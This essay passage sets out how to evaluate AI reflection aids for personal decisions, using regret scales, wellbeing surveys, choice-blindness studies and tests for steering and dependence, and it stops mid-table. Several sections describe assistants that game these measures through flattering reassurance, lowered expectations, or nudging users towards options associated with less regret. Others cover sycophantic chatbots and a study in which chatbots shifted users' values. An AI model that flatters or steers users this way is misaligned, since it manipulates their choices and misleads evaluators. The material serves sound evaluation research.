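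In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such reversals last. They had 140 people recruited on a Swedish campus rate political proposals on a tablet, which secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. People accepted about half of the switched answers as their own. When they answered again a week later, 41% of their answers to those questions were on the opposite side from their original answers, compared with 12% for questions the tablet had left alone.

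That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a switch if they hadn't been confident to begin with. Within a few minutes, opinions on all switched answers, including those that people corrected, had moved 12.8 points further towards the false position on a 100-point scale than opinions on untouched answers. After a week the difference was 4.6 points. A similar study with faces found no effect after a week. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that switched answers didn't change how people intended to vote. It also found that people were less confident in switched answers even when they hadn't noticed the switch, so it may help to ask Ruth how sure she is of each thing she reports.

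In the Swedish study, half of the participants had to explain each answer, while the others only confirmed it. Soon afterwards, people who had explained a switched answer had moved about 10 points further than people who had only confirmed one, and a second experiment with 232 people reproduced the pattern. This matters for reflection aids because they routinely ask for explanations. If an assistant wrongly tells Ruth, "You said that being near your family matters less to you now", and asks why, she may supply a reason, come to believe it and endorse the result months later. Evaluators should therefore check the assistant's summaries against what users actually wrote.

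### Telling users how the assistant influenced them

Ruth can't properly approve of an influence that she doesn't know about. Before asking for her view, the evaluator could tell her that the assistant asked twelve questions about her career and three about her family, and that its users were 15 percentage points more likely to accept their job offers than people who used a written form. The evaluator can't say whether the assistant swayed Ruth, since a trial measures only the average effect, but Ruth can take the information into account.

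Any such account sounds slightly sinister, so people might withdraw their approval of a perfectly good assistant. To allow for this, the evaluator can randomly choose half of each group to read an account first, and give people who used the form an equally detailed one about how its questions might have affected them. The results might look like this:

| Approve of how they formed their preference | No account | After reading an account | Drop |
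|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Written form | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

Without the accounts, the two aids would have looked equally good. The extra 20-point drop suggests that users object to something the assistant in particular did.

If approval holds up, the result is harder to interpret. Ruth may have considered the influence and decided her reasons were sound, or the preference it gave her may be shaping her judgment of the influence. Learning about an influence doesn't reliably undo it. The people in the face experiment still preferred the faces they had "chosen" after the researchers told them the choices had been random. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes on social issues even though researchers had warned them of its bias. Neither experiment tested a reflection aid, but both suggest that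 telling people about an influence is better at uncovering objections than at restoring the views they would otherwise have held.

### Asking the earlier Ruth

The evaluator can also consult Ruth before the assistant can influence her. She could record her preference and values, along with what should and shouldn't change her mind. She might write, "I'd be glad to change my mind because I found out something about the job, or because of what my sister says. I don't want to be worn down." Months later, coders can compare this statement with the transcript and with the reasons she then gives. A written statement is also more reliable than her memory, because people readily accept false accounts of their own opinions. People in the comparison group should write one too.

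Earlier selves have failings too, mainly that they know less. Doctors have long asked patients to record their end-of-life wishes for others to follow later. Murali and colleagues concluded that these wishes change too much to rely on, and recommended preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes. Some of the changes they describe were associated with a recent hospital stay or with how well patients understood their prognosis, and others with distress or depression. A patient who has learned more about her illness has a good claim to overrule her earlier self, and a better one than a patient in a passing low mood.

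The evaluator should therefore not reject a conclusion just because Ruth would have rejected it earlier. If she wrote that she would never leave her parents, then learned from them that they wanted her to go, she is better placed to judge now. Her earlier objections to particular methods deserve more weight, because nothing she has learned about the job makes it more acceptable to wear her down. If the transcript shows that the assistant asked her nine times which way she was leaning, the evaluator should count that against the assistant, even if Ruth now says she's glad it asked.

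## Measuring regret and separating it from luck

Decision regret is distress or self-reproach about a past choice. Ruth may regret leaving her old job even if she is glad the assistant kept asking her questions. Lower regret may be a sign that a reflection aid worked, because people who know what they want should less often wish they had chosen differently. But regret also depends on how things turn out, which neither Ruth nor the assistant fully controls.

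### The Decision Regret Scale

Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published the usual questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale, in 2003. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page offers it on the same terms as the Decisional Conflict Scale. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). A year after moving, Ruth might answer like this (one statement is slightly shortened):

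| Statement | Ruth's answer | Rating | Rating used |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | agree | 2 | 2 |
| I regret the choice that was made | disagree | 4 | 2 |
| I would go for the same choice again | neither | 3 | 3 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | strongly disagree | 5 | 1 |
| The decision was a wise one | agree | 2 | 2 |

Two of the statements express regret, so the evaluator reverses their ratings by subtracting them from 6. The evaluator then averages the five ratings, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25, which gives a score from 0 (no regret) to 100 (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022, *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*). Ruth's average is 2, so she scores 25. The scoring instructions in the PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* leave out the reversing and averaging, so an evaluator who followed them literally would give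 200 points to someone with no regret.

Researchers often count scores above 25 as important regret, though Naye, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues (2025) note in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* that there is no standard cut-off. Ruth's score is just low enough not to count, but it would have been 30 if she had disagreed that she would make the same choice again. The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many people are counted. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The burden of choice*, asked 615 Chinese doctors about their choice of specialty and found high regret in 9.4% of them, using a cut-off of 66. But 47% scored 34 or more, so at least 47% would have been counted under the usual cut-off of 25.

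The scale is usually reliable. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, cite Cronbach's alpha values from 0.81 to 0.92. But alpha was only 0.40 among the lung cancer patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*. Diotaiuti and colleagues tested the scale outside medicine, on Italian students' everyday choices, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house, and found good internal consistency.

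### Scores near zero, and the cost of asking

Many people report no regret. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, 49% of 108 men treated for prostate cancer scored 0 for regret, and the average was 11. No aid could have lowered the scores of the men at 0. In *Longitudinal regret and information satisfaction after deciding*, a trial of a decision aid in 18 Dutch hospitals, 43 patients (15%) regretted their treatment after a year, so any difference between the groups would have depended on a few dozen people.

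Harder decisions leave more room for improvement. Naye and colleagues asked 1,373 Canadians about their most difficult decision in treating chronic pain. Their regret scores averaged 28.8, and only 16% scored 0. The Chinese doctors averaged 34.9 for a career choice, which suggests a trial with people like Ruth might not have so many scores near zero. As with decisional conflict, the evaluator should report the spread of scores as well as the average.

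Asking people about regret can also distress them. Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, describe a breast cancer patient who began to feel regret because researchers had asked her about it. This is a single case, but Ruth could be getting on with her life until an evaluator asks whether moving did her a lot of harm. Asking both groups keeps the comparison fair but doesn't prevent the distress, so the evaluator should warn people about the questions, let them skip any, and ask no more often than necessary.

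### What people regret

Regret can be about the option, the outcome or the process. Ruth has option regret if she thinks she should have stayed, even though nothing has gone wrong in the new city. She has outcome regret if the company collapses and she wishes she had avoided the collapse. She has process regret if she is sorry she didn't talk to her sister before accepting, and she may feel this even if she loves the job.

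*The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions* (Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn) reviewed regret questionnaires because research had shown that regret is more than a single feeling. Three of the five statements in the Decision Regret Scale concern the option: whether it was the right decision, whether the person regrets it, and whether they would choose it again. The statement about harm concerns the outcome. "The decision was a wise one" comes closest to the process, but Ruth could agree with it simply because things went well. None of the five is about how she decided, which is what a reflection aid most directly affects.

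The statement about harm may also pick up disappointment. *Regret and disappointment scale* separates the two by what people compare their situation with. People feel regret when they think another choice would have turned out better, and disappointment when they wish events had gone better. If Ruth's new employer collapses in the same week as her old one, she has good reason to be disappointed but little reason to regret moving.

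### How luck changes the average

Outcome luck is the part of how a choice turned out that the chooser could not have foreseen. Suppose 100 people use an assistant and another 100 use a written form, and both groups choose equally well. Everyone whose choice turns out badly scores 60 for regret, and everyone else scores 10. By chance, 10 people in the assistant group and 20 in the other have bad results:

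| | Bad results | Good results | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10 people × 60 | 90 people × 10 | 1,500 ÷ 100 = 15 |
| Written form | 20 people × 60 | 80 people × 10 | 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 |

The assistant appears to have reduced regret by a quarter, although nobody who used it chose any better.

Studies of real decisions also find more regret after bad outcomes. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (Andersen, Butler and colleagues, 2023) asked 748 people about decisions they had made on life support for a relative or friend. Six months later, regret was 10.1 points higher if the patient had died or was severely disabled (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 17.0). But decisions about the sickest patients may also have been the hardest, so the gap may not all be luck. The full statistical model, which also included how people had decided and what they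 chose, explained only about 6% of the variation in regret.

Expectations seem to matter as much as results in determining regret. Wallis, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Association of treatment modality, functional outcomes, and baseline characteristics with treatment-related regret*, followed men with prostate cancer. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Prostate cancer treatment regret* (2021), the strongest predictors of regret among these 2,072 men were how well they thought the treatment had worked, and how bad its side effects had been, compared with what they had expected.

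Current mood and circumstances probably affect the answers too. Among the Chinese doctors, those with more burnout and less job satisfaction regretted their specialty more. They answered all the questions at once, so the burnout may have caused the regret or resulted from it. Zhang and colleagues followed 227 people in Shanghai who were making decisions for unconscious patients. Those who were more anxious at three months were more likely to have high regret at six months. If Ruth has a bullying manager, she may well score higher on regret than someone who chose just as carefully and got a kind one.

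There is also evidence that regret reflects how people decide. *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* found more regret later among men who had felt rushed. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) found more regret two weeks after a consultation among patients who had felt torn during it. An assistant that pressed Ruth to decide might therefore do badly on a later regret scale, even if it did well on decisional conflict. However, people prone to doubt may feel more rushed and more regretful whether or not anyone pressed them.

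### When to ask

Regret can rise before it falls. In the Shanghai study, average regret scores were 15.2 one month after the patient lost consciousness, 19.2 at three months and 13.6 at six months. Over longer periods, regret may change less. Wallis and colleagues found similar results three and five years after diagnosis. *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret* compares their overall regret rate of 13% at five years with 14.6% at fifteen years in another group of prostate cancer patients.

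The date of the follow-up can also favour one option. Diotaiuti and colleagues cite research in which people mostly regretted things they had done when thinking about the past week, but more often regretted things they hadn't done when thinking about the past year. If this holds for job offers, people who moved will report more regret at one month, and people who stayed will report more later. An evaluator needs both early and late follow-ups, because an assistant that steered everyone towards staying could pass the first and fail the second.

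### Regretting a good decision

In *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment*, Selby, Aquina and Pawlik discuss a woman with breast cancer who chose to have the whole breast removed to avoid radiotherapy, then regretted having the more disfiguring operation. They advise her doctor to look at how he or she and the patient made the decision before treating her regret as a failure. She had a reason for her choice, and learned how much the disfigurement mattered to her only by living with it.

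The opposite case is easier to miss because contented people don't complain. Someone who accepts a job without reading the contract may happen to get friendly colleagues and never score above 0 for regret.

Careful people may regret more. Among the Italian students, those who described themselves as rational decision-makers reported more regret, and those who put decisions off or made them on impulse reported less. The choices were imaginary and mostly trivial, so the result is weak evidence about a decision like moving city. But *What we regret most . . . and why* (2005) also found that people feel more intense regret in areas of life where they see more opportunity, and that career ranked second to education among people's biggest regrets. A good assistant might help Ruth notice that she could ask her present employer for a raise or look for a third job nearby. She might then regret her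 choice more, because she would have more alternatives to compare it with.

Better information can also reduce regret for good reasons. Andersen and colleagues cite work suggesting that people feel more regret when they know little about the option they gave up, because they can imagine it going well. If Ruth has worked out what staying would have been like, she is less likely to idealise it.

### How an assistant could lower regret without helping

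Reassurance is the easiest way to lower regret scores without improving preferences. If Ruth can return to the assistant after she moves, it can tell her that she made a wise decision and that anyone would have done the same. Two of the five statements ask whether the decision was right and whether it was wise, so she would be repeating what it told her. The reassurance may be kind, but it can't have improved a preference she formed a year earlier. The evaluator should record contact after the decision, and could randomly choose which users keep access to the assistant.

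Lowering expectations would also reduce regret, if the prostate cancer findings carry over. An assistant could tell everyone that new jobs are usually dull and new cities lonely, and most people would be pleasantly surprised. Correcting Ruth's unrealistic hopes would help her, so the evaluator needs to know whether her expectations became more accurate or just gloomier. Before she moves, she could predict her rent, her working hours and how often she will see her parents, and the evaluator could compare these predictions with what happens. Forecasts that are consistently too gloomy would indicate that the assistant had lowered expectations too far.

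The assistant could also encourage people to choose whatever others regret least. Among the men Wallis and colleagues studied, 16% of those who had surgery felt regret, compared with 7% of those whose doctors monitored the cancer without treating it at first. If these rates stayed the same whoever chose each option, an aid that moved 20 men in every 100 from surgery to monitoring would prevent about two cases of regret, whether or not monitoring suited those men. A trial could miss an effect this small. A Dutch thesis, *Treatment decision making in patients with prostatic disorders*, reports that men who used a decision aid chose monitoring more often but had no less regret after a year.

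Anticipated regret, the regret people expect to feel, makes this kind of steering easy. In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making*, 184 healthy women imagined having breast cancer and choosing between removal of the tumour and removal of the whole breast. Half used a standard decision aid, and the others used one that also described regret after surgery. The researchers considered the tumour-only operation less likely to cause regret, and 77% of women using the standard aid chose it, compared with 91% of those using the other aid. Some women may have thought of something important they would otherwise have missed. Others may have copied the average patient even if, like Selby and colleagues' patient, they wanted to avoid radiotherapy.

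People may also overestimate how much regret will affect them, as research cited in *Regret and disappointment scale* suggests. If the assistant asks Ruth only whether she would regret moving, she may give too much weight to a feeling that would pass. It should ask about both options and exactly what she would regret. Leder, Florack and Keller point out that most studies of anticipated regret are about the option people choose, but people can also expect to regret how they decided. Thinking "I'd never forgive myself for not asking Dad" would lead Ruth to ask her father without pushing her towards either city.

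### Trying to remove the luck

One remedy is to ask only about the process, with statements such as "I wish I had looked into more before deciding." In *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects*, van Tol-Geerdink reports a trial that used new scales to measure different parts of regret. But people may not keep the parts separate. *Regret concerning treatment decisions in patients with primary or secondary brain tumors* found correlations of .51 to .67 between specific components of regret, and concluded that a single overall score had advantages. Ruth may also judge how she decided by what happened next, a possibility Wright (2004) investigated in *The Influence of Regret on Choice*. If the company collapses, she may feel that she should have checked its accounts, even if they looked healthy.

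An evaluator can test whether luck affects people's answers to process questions. Some people in the trial will suffer events that nobody could have predicted, such as an office closing because of a sudden illness in a new manager's family. On average, these people probably decided as carefully as everyone else. If they report more process regret, luck is still affecting their answers.

Statistical adjustment compares people whose choices turned out equally well, so it removes the effect of luck but also any benefit the assistant had by improving results. In the example with 100 people in each group, regret was 60 after every bad result and 10 after every good one, so the adjusted difference between the groups is zero. That is correct if the assistant's users had fewer bad results by luck. But if they had fewer because the assistant got them to check their employers' finances, the adjusted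 difference would still be zero, even though the assistant had spared ten people a bad job.

The evaluator should therefore adjust only for events that the decision-maker couldn't have foreseen or influenced. Coders who don't know which group people were in can identify these events from a short account of what happened. They should rely on facts, such as whether the office closed, and not on how satisfied people feel, which is too close to regret itself. Publishing the results with and without the adjustment lets readers see how much the findings depend on the coders' judgments.

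Asking about regret before the result is known avoids most outcome luck. Kirkebøen and Teigen (2011), in *Pre‐outcome regret*, argue that people often feel regret at this stage, though most research ignores it. Wong, Ching and colleagues (2015), in *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, offered 4,341 people in Hong Kong a choice between two bowel cancer tests and asked about regret immediately after they chose. By the study's cut-off, 2.8% regretted their choice. People who had felt under pressure were more likely to have some regret, with odds about 2.3 to 2.6 times those of people who had felt little or none. Regret reported right after choosing also predicted missed tests later.

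For Ruth, the best time to ask about regret might be after she has signed the contract but before she starts work, when her answer can't yet reflect a bad manager or a failing company. But her answer also can't reflect what she will learn about herself by living away from her family, and regret is hard to tell apart from ordinary doubt at that point. The flattering assistant would do well on this measure, because nothing has happened yet to contradict it.

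Random assignment makes luck fair, since neither group is more likely to suffer a takeover or a bad landlord, but the groups' actual luck will still differ. Suppose each person has a 15% chance of a bad result, which adds 50 points of regret. With *n* people in each group, the typical difference in average regret from luck alone is

$$50\sqrt{\frac{2 \times .15 \times .85}{n}}$$

With 100 people per group, this is about 2.5 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 5 points in either direction. The assistant's apparent 5-point advantage in the earlier example is about that size. With 400 per group, the range shrinks to 2.5 points either way, and with 1,600, to about 1.2. Pooled trials of patient decision aids have found no clear effect on regret, and any single trial could miss a small effect because of this kind of noise.

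A large sample doesn't help if the people with the most regret stop replying. The brain tumour study reports that this may have happened with its questionnaires. Someone who moved, hated it and went home within three months may not want to fill in a form about it.

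## Measuring wellbeing after the choice

If a reflection aid helps people want what is good for them, their lives should go better afterwards. This makes wellbeing an appealing measure, and the closest one to the last of the five meanings of "better", a preference that is better for Ruth's life whatever she thinks of it. Nobody can observe the year Ruth would have had without the assistant, so an evaluator has to compare average wellbeing between groups. But wellbeing has many causes besides one decision, and an assistant can affect it without affecting the decision.

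### Mood, satisfaction and purpose

Wellbeing questions cover at least three different things. OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), guidance for national statistics offices from an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps them separate:

| | What people rate | Period it covers | When to ask in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | how happy, calm, worried or sad they felt | a moment, a day or two weeks | repeatedly, before and after the choice takes effect |
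| Life satisfaction | their life as a whole, from 0 to 10 | "these days" | before the session, then months after the choice takes effect |
| Purpose | how far "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", from 0 to 10 | none specified | at the same times as life satisfaction |

These can move in different directions. Six months after moving, Ruth might be tired and lonely most evenings, fairly satisfied with her life, and surer than ever that her work is worth doing.

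Mood straight after the session mostly reflects the session. Mood measured later is better evidence of how the user's life is going, but one day is a poor sample. The OECD considers its questions about "yesterday" unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, and would prefer at least 5,000, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. A smaller trial could use the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Each answer is worth 0 to 5 points, and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score out of 100.

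The result can also depend on which mood questions the evaluator chooses. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, found that the app improved positive mood relative to the control group but made no detectable difference to negative mood. An evaluator should preregister which of the two is the main outcome. The OECD also advises asking about life satisfaction early in a questionnaire, away from questions that stir up strong feelings, so Ruth should rate her life satisfaction before anyone asks whether she regrets moving.

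Some effects take time to appear. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who had stopped using AI differed from the control group in their sense of competence and autonomy two weeks after the experiment ended, but not on the day it ended. But later follow-ups reach fewer participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of a companion chatbot and reached only 439 of them about a year later.

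### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships, then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

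The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the model gave advice about a problem in the participant's chosen area. These eight covered every combination of three features: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about a hobby or interest. Participants answered wellbeing questions before the conversation and straight after it, and about 95% returned to answer them again two to three weeks later.

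At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model had also made suggestions. Giving the model access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one score. Straight after the conversation, wellbeing had changed 0.09 points less favourably in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation near 1, so the gap was small. By the follow-up it had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better for the advice groups. Wellbeing had also returned to roughly its starting level in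 the advice and hobby groups.

At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 points more than people who didn't. In the hobby group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 points more than those who didn't. The 0.11-point difference therefore doesn't prove that the advice works, though a company could easily present it as proof. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who were ready to make changes both followed the advice and felt better.

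The trial is good evidence that a short conversation can influence what people do without making them measurably happier within three weeks. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because every group talked to the chatbot.

The UK trial is weaker evidence about aids that ask questions. Its model gave advice, and a reflection aid gives none to follow, so the 75.6% figure doesn't apply. Working out one's own reasons might be more beneficial than receiving someone else's, but in the career-reflection trial, the agent that asked questions left people with a slightly lower sense of purpose than journaling did. Most participants in the UK trial also discussed fairly low-stakes problems, and three weeks would be too soon to learn anything about Ruth's move. The early dip probably does apply to reflection aids, because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking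 about a hobby. An evaluator who compared a reflection aid with a chat about films, and measured mood at the end of the session, would put the aid at a disadvantage.

### What a coin toss can reveal

If users of an assistant end up happier, the evaluator may want to know whether their choices were the reason. When the choice is whether to move, for example, comparing people who moved with people who stayed can't establish this, because the two groups differed to begin with. Researchers can't order anyone to move, but they can randomly encourage some people to do it.

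In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) measured wellbeing after a choice using a website where people who were struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. They picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", and heads usually meant making the change. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Two and six months after their toss, Levitt asked people what they had done and how happy they were on a 10-point scale.

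For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, people who had made a change were about 1 point happier after six months than people who hadn't. That is the misleading comparison. The coin offers a better one, because chance alone determined who got heads. People who got heads were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change, so the coin swayed roughly one person in nine. If it affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the whole difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups must come from those people:

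$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{average happiness after heads} - \text{average happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads} - \text{share who changed after tails}}$$

Levitt estimated this effect at 2.15 points after six months, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 points between the two groups (0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.1). The estimate after two months was 0.55 and could easily have been due to chance. There was no clear effect for less important decisions at either time. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes.

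The estimate applies only to people whose decision a coin toss could change, not to people with firm views. That suits research on reflection aids, whose users are often just as torn. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error, as happened with "Should I move?", the question closest to Ruth's. The coin changed the share of people who had moved after two months by only 0.4 percentage points, so the formula gave a meaningless effect of 56 points on a 10-point scale.

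The sample was unusual as well. Levitt recruited largely through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, which he co-created, so participants tended to be young, male, highly educated and willing to let a coin toss influence their lives. They reported their own actions and happiness, and many stopped replying. Levitt could partly check for these problems because about 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who also answered surveys. Judging by these reports, 75% of people who had followed the coin toss completed the six-month survey, against 68% of those who hadn't. He calculates that this gap could account for a quarter or more of the toss's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. Friends' ratings of how much happier the changers were matched the changers' own, but there were too few ratings to check the 2.15 figure.

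It is also hard to verify that the coin affected people's wellbeing only through their choices. Someone who got heads but didn't make the change might have felt like a coward every time the survey arrived.

### Random encouragement in a trial of an aid

An evaluator can't replace the coin toss in this formula with random assignment to the assistant. Random assignment shows whether the assistant made people happier overall, but the assistant may do so by amusing or consoling them, and the formula would wrongly count that gain as an effect of their choices.

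Random encouragement is more useful when the evaluator can't control who uses the aid. Suppose a careers service has 2,000 clients with job offers and a chatbot open to all of them. It sends a randomly chosen half a personal invitation, and 60% of that half use the chatbot, compared with 20% of the others. A year later, average life satisfaction is 6.9 among those invited and 6.8 among the rest. The estimated effect of the chatbot on people who used it because of the invitation is the difference in satisfaction (0.1) divided by the difference in use (0.4), or 0.25 points. The invitation must not affect satisfaction except through use of the chatbot, so a plain message is better than one that offers sympathy.

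The coin-toss study also suggests that users' happiness can be a misleading measure of an aid. The coin toss used no information about people's lives and gave them no reasons, yet it apparently made some of them happier. If people who are torn tend to be too cautious, an assistant could raise wellbeing by telling everyone to make the change. Researchers could test for this by adding a comparison group that receives only a short message in favour of change. If the assistant's users were no happier than that group, its hour of questions about their lives would have had no additional benefit that this measure could detect.

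### When a better choice doesn't raise the score

Most people who use an aid will choose what they would have chosen anyway. Suppose an aid improves the decisions of 10 people in every 100, and their life satisfaction rises by half a point each on the 0–10 scale. The average across all 100 rises by only 0.05 points. Illness, new relationships and luck in how the choice turns out will change individual scores far more than that, so a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect the benefit.

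Narrower questions relate more directly to the decision. The OECD has a set of questions about people's satisfaction with parts of their lives, including their job, their personal relationships and the time they have for things they enjoy. If Ruth moves, she may become more satisfied with her job but less satisfied with her relationships. The evaluator should report both, because an assistant that steered everyone towards better-paid work could look excellent if only job satisfaction were reported.

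Adaptation can hide a difference too. Many psychologists think people get used to new circumstances and drift back towards their usual level of happiness. Levitt found little sign of this, since the benefit of a big change looked larger after six months than after two, but his data end at six months. If Ruth is as happy in five years as she would have been at home, the choice may still have mattered a great deal to her in the meantime. And if she has got used to a worse life, her recovery doesn't show that she chose well.

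Some people also knowingly choose something other than happiness. Suppose Ruth stays to look after her father, expecting two hard years. Her mood and satisfaction with life both fall. A question about purpose may capture what she gained, but it may not, since people can do their duty without finding it fulfilling. Her scores don't include her father's better days. An evaluator who used wellbeing as the main outcome would favour an assistant that talked her out of staying.

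It helps to ask people beforehand what they hope the choice will do and what they are willing to give up for it. If Ruth wrote that she would probably be less happy but wanted to stay anyway, a later fall in her satisfaction is no evidence that her preference was bad. If she wrote that she was staying because she would be miserable anywhere else, the same fall is some evidence that it was.

### Comfort without better preferences

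Talking to a chatbot can lift someone's mood even when they have no decision to make. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people chatted with an AI and 193 wrote journal entries about the same topics, such as gratitude, guilt or a time they had felt depressed. People were happier after chatting than after writing on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was largest for the unhappiest topics. The chatbot's tone followed people's but was nearly always more cheerful, and on unhappy topics people's messages grew more positive as the conversation went on.

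So if Ruth feels better after an hour with the assistant than she would have after an hour with a form, that may be the only benefit. She may also feel more certain. Stanford (2026) reports a study in which overly agreeable chatbots left people more convinced they were in the right, and people preferred these chatbots to less agreeable ones.

Much of this appeal fades with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks and varied how warm and friendly it was. In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Participants never found the friendlier versions more helpful, and the month of conversations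 had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

Waiting doesn't always remove the effect of comfort, however. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people see a breakup differently. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group (*d* = −0.26). This follow-up was exploratory, and the advantage had been larger after a week, but the result suggests that a comforting conversation can still affect scores weeks later. Feeling less distressed doesn't show that someone better understands what they want from their next relationship.

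As with regret, an assistant that Ruth can return to after moving could raise her score without having improved the preference she acted on. If it listens when she is lonely on Sunday evenings and suggests a choir, her life satisfaction might rise from 6 to 7.

To help separate comfort from better choices, the evaluator could compare the assistant with an equally warm chat about something else. The evaluator could also measure wellbeing after people have decided but before their lives have changed, for example in the week before Ruth moves. If the assistant's users already have higher wellbeing than the comparison group at that point, the difference can't come from living in the right city, although it might come from relief at having settled the question. If the difference appears only later, and users no longer have access to the assistant, better choices become a more plausible explanation.

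## Checking for steering and dependence

Ruth could be happier after moving even if the assistant had, in effect, made the decision for her. Steering occurs when users' preferences move in a direction that comes from the assistant rather than from their own reasons. Dependence occurs when users become less able or willing to decide without the assistant. An evaluator has to check for each separately, because an assistant can steer someone who uses it only once, and people can come to depend on an assistant that doesn't steer them.

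### A thinking partner that shifted people's values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a September 2026 experiment that compared chatting about a dilemma with reading a fixed AI-written text. The 200 US participants read three dilemmas that real people had posted online, including one about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner liked the current city. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice for the poster and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

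Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read the fixed text. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions didn't mention values. The fixed text restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire describes people who hold various values, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The main score is the average rating for personal values, such as independence and achievement, minus the average for social values, such as tradition and caring for others. Someone who averages 4.2 for personal values and 4.6 for social values scores −0.4.

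Compared with the fixed-text group, people moved towards personal values by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 after Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 after Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of the shift came from values about success and status, while participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the fixed-text group were between −0.06 and +0.08 and could easily have been due to chance.

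Even a shift this brief can matter, because it was present while people were deciding what to advise. If Ruth accepts the offer at the end of her session, her usual priorities will return too late to affect her decision. But the researchers didn't score which option people recommended, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift changed anyone's advice. Participants were also considering other people's dilemmas, not their own. The chat groups spent about four minutes longer on the task, so some of the effect may come from the extra time.

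Participants rated the chatbots on seven measures, including quality, likeability and trust. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which was not statistically significant. With 150 people, the study could have missed a modest link, but an evaluator can't rely on a satisfaction survey to detect steering.

It is less clear whether this was steering. The paper connects the shift to earlier findings that chatbots tend to express individualistic Western values, and people did shift in the same direction with all three companies' models. However, discussing a dilemma at length with anyone might make people think more about their own ambitions. All three chatbots had the same instructions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

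### Giving the assistant opposite leanings

The best available test for steering is to create a leaning deliberately. The evaluator builds one version of the assistant that leans towards moving and another that leans towards staying, then randomly assigns each person to one of them. The leanings should resemble ones that could arise by accident. For instance, one version might ask three questions about work for every question about family, and the other might do the reverse. Because assignment is random, both groups bring the same mix of reasons on average, so any difference in their final preferences beyond chance must come from the assistant.

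Suppose 200 people with job offers use each version, and two more groups of 200 use the ordinary assistant or a written form:

| | Accept the job |
|---|---|
| Version that leans towards moving | 66% |
| Ordinary assistant | 60% |
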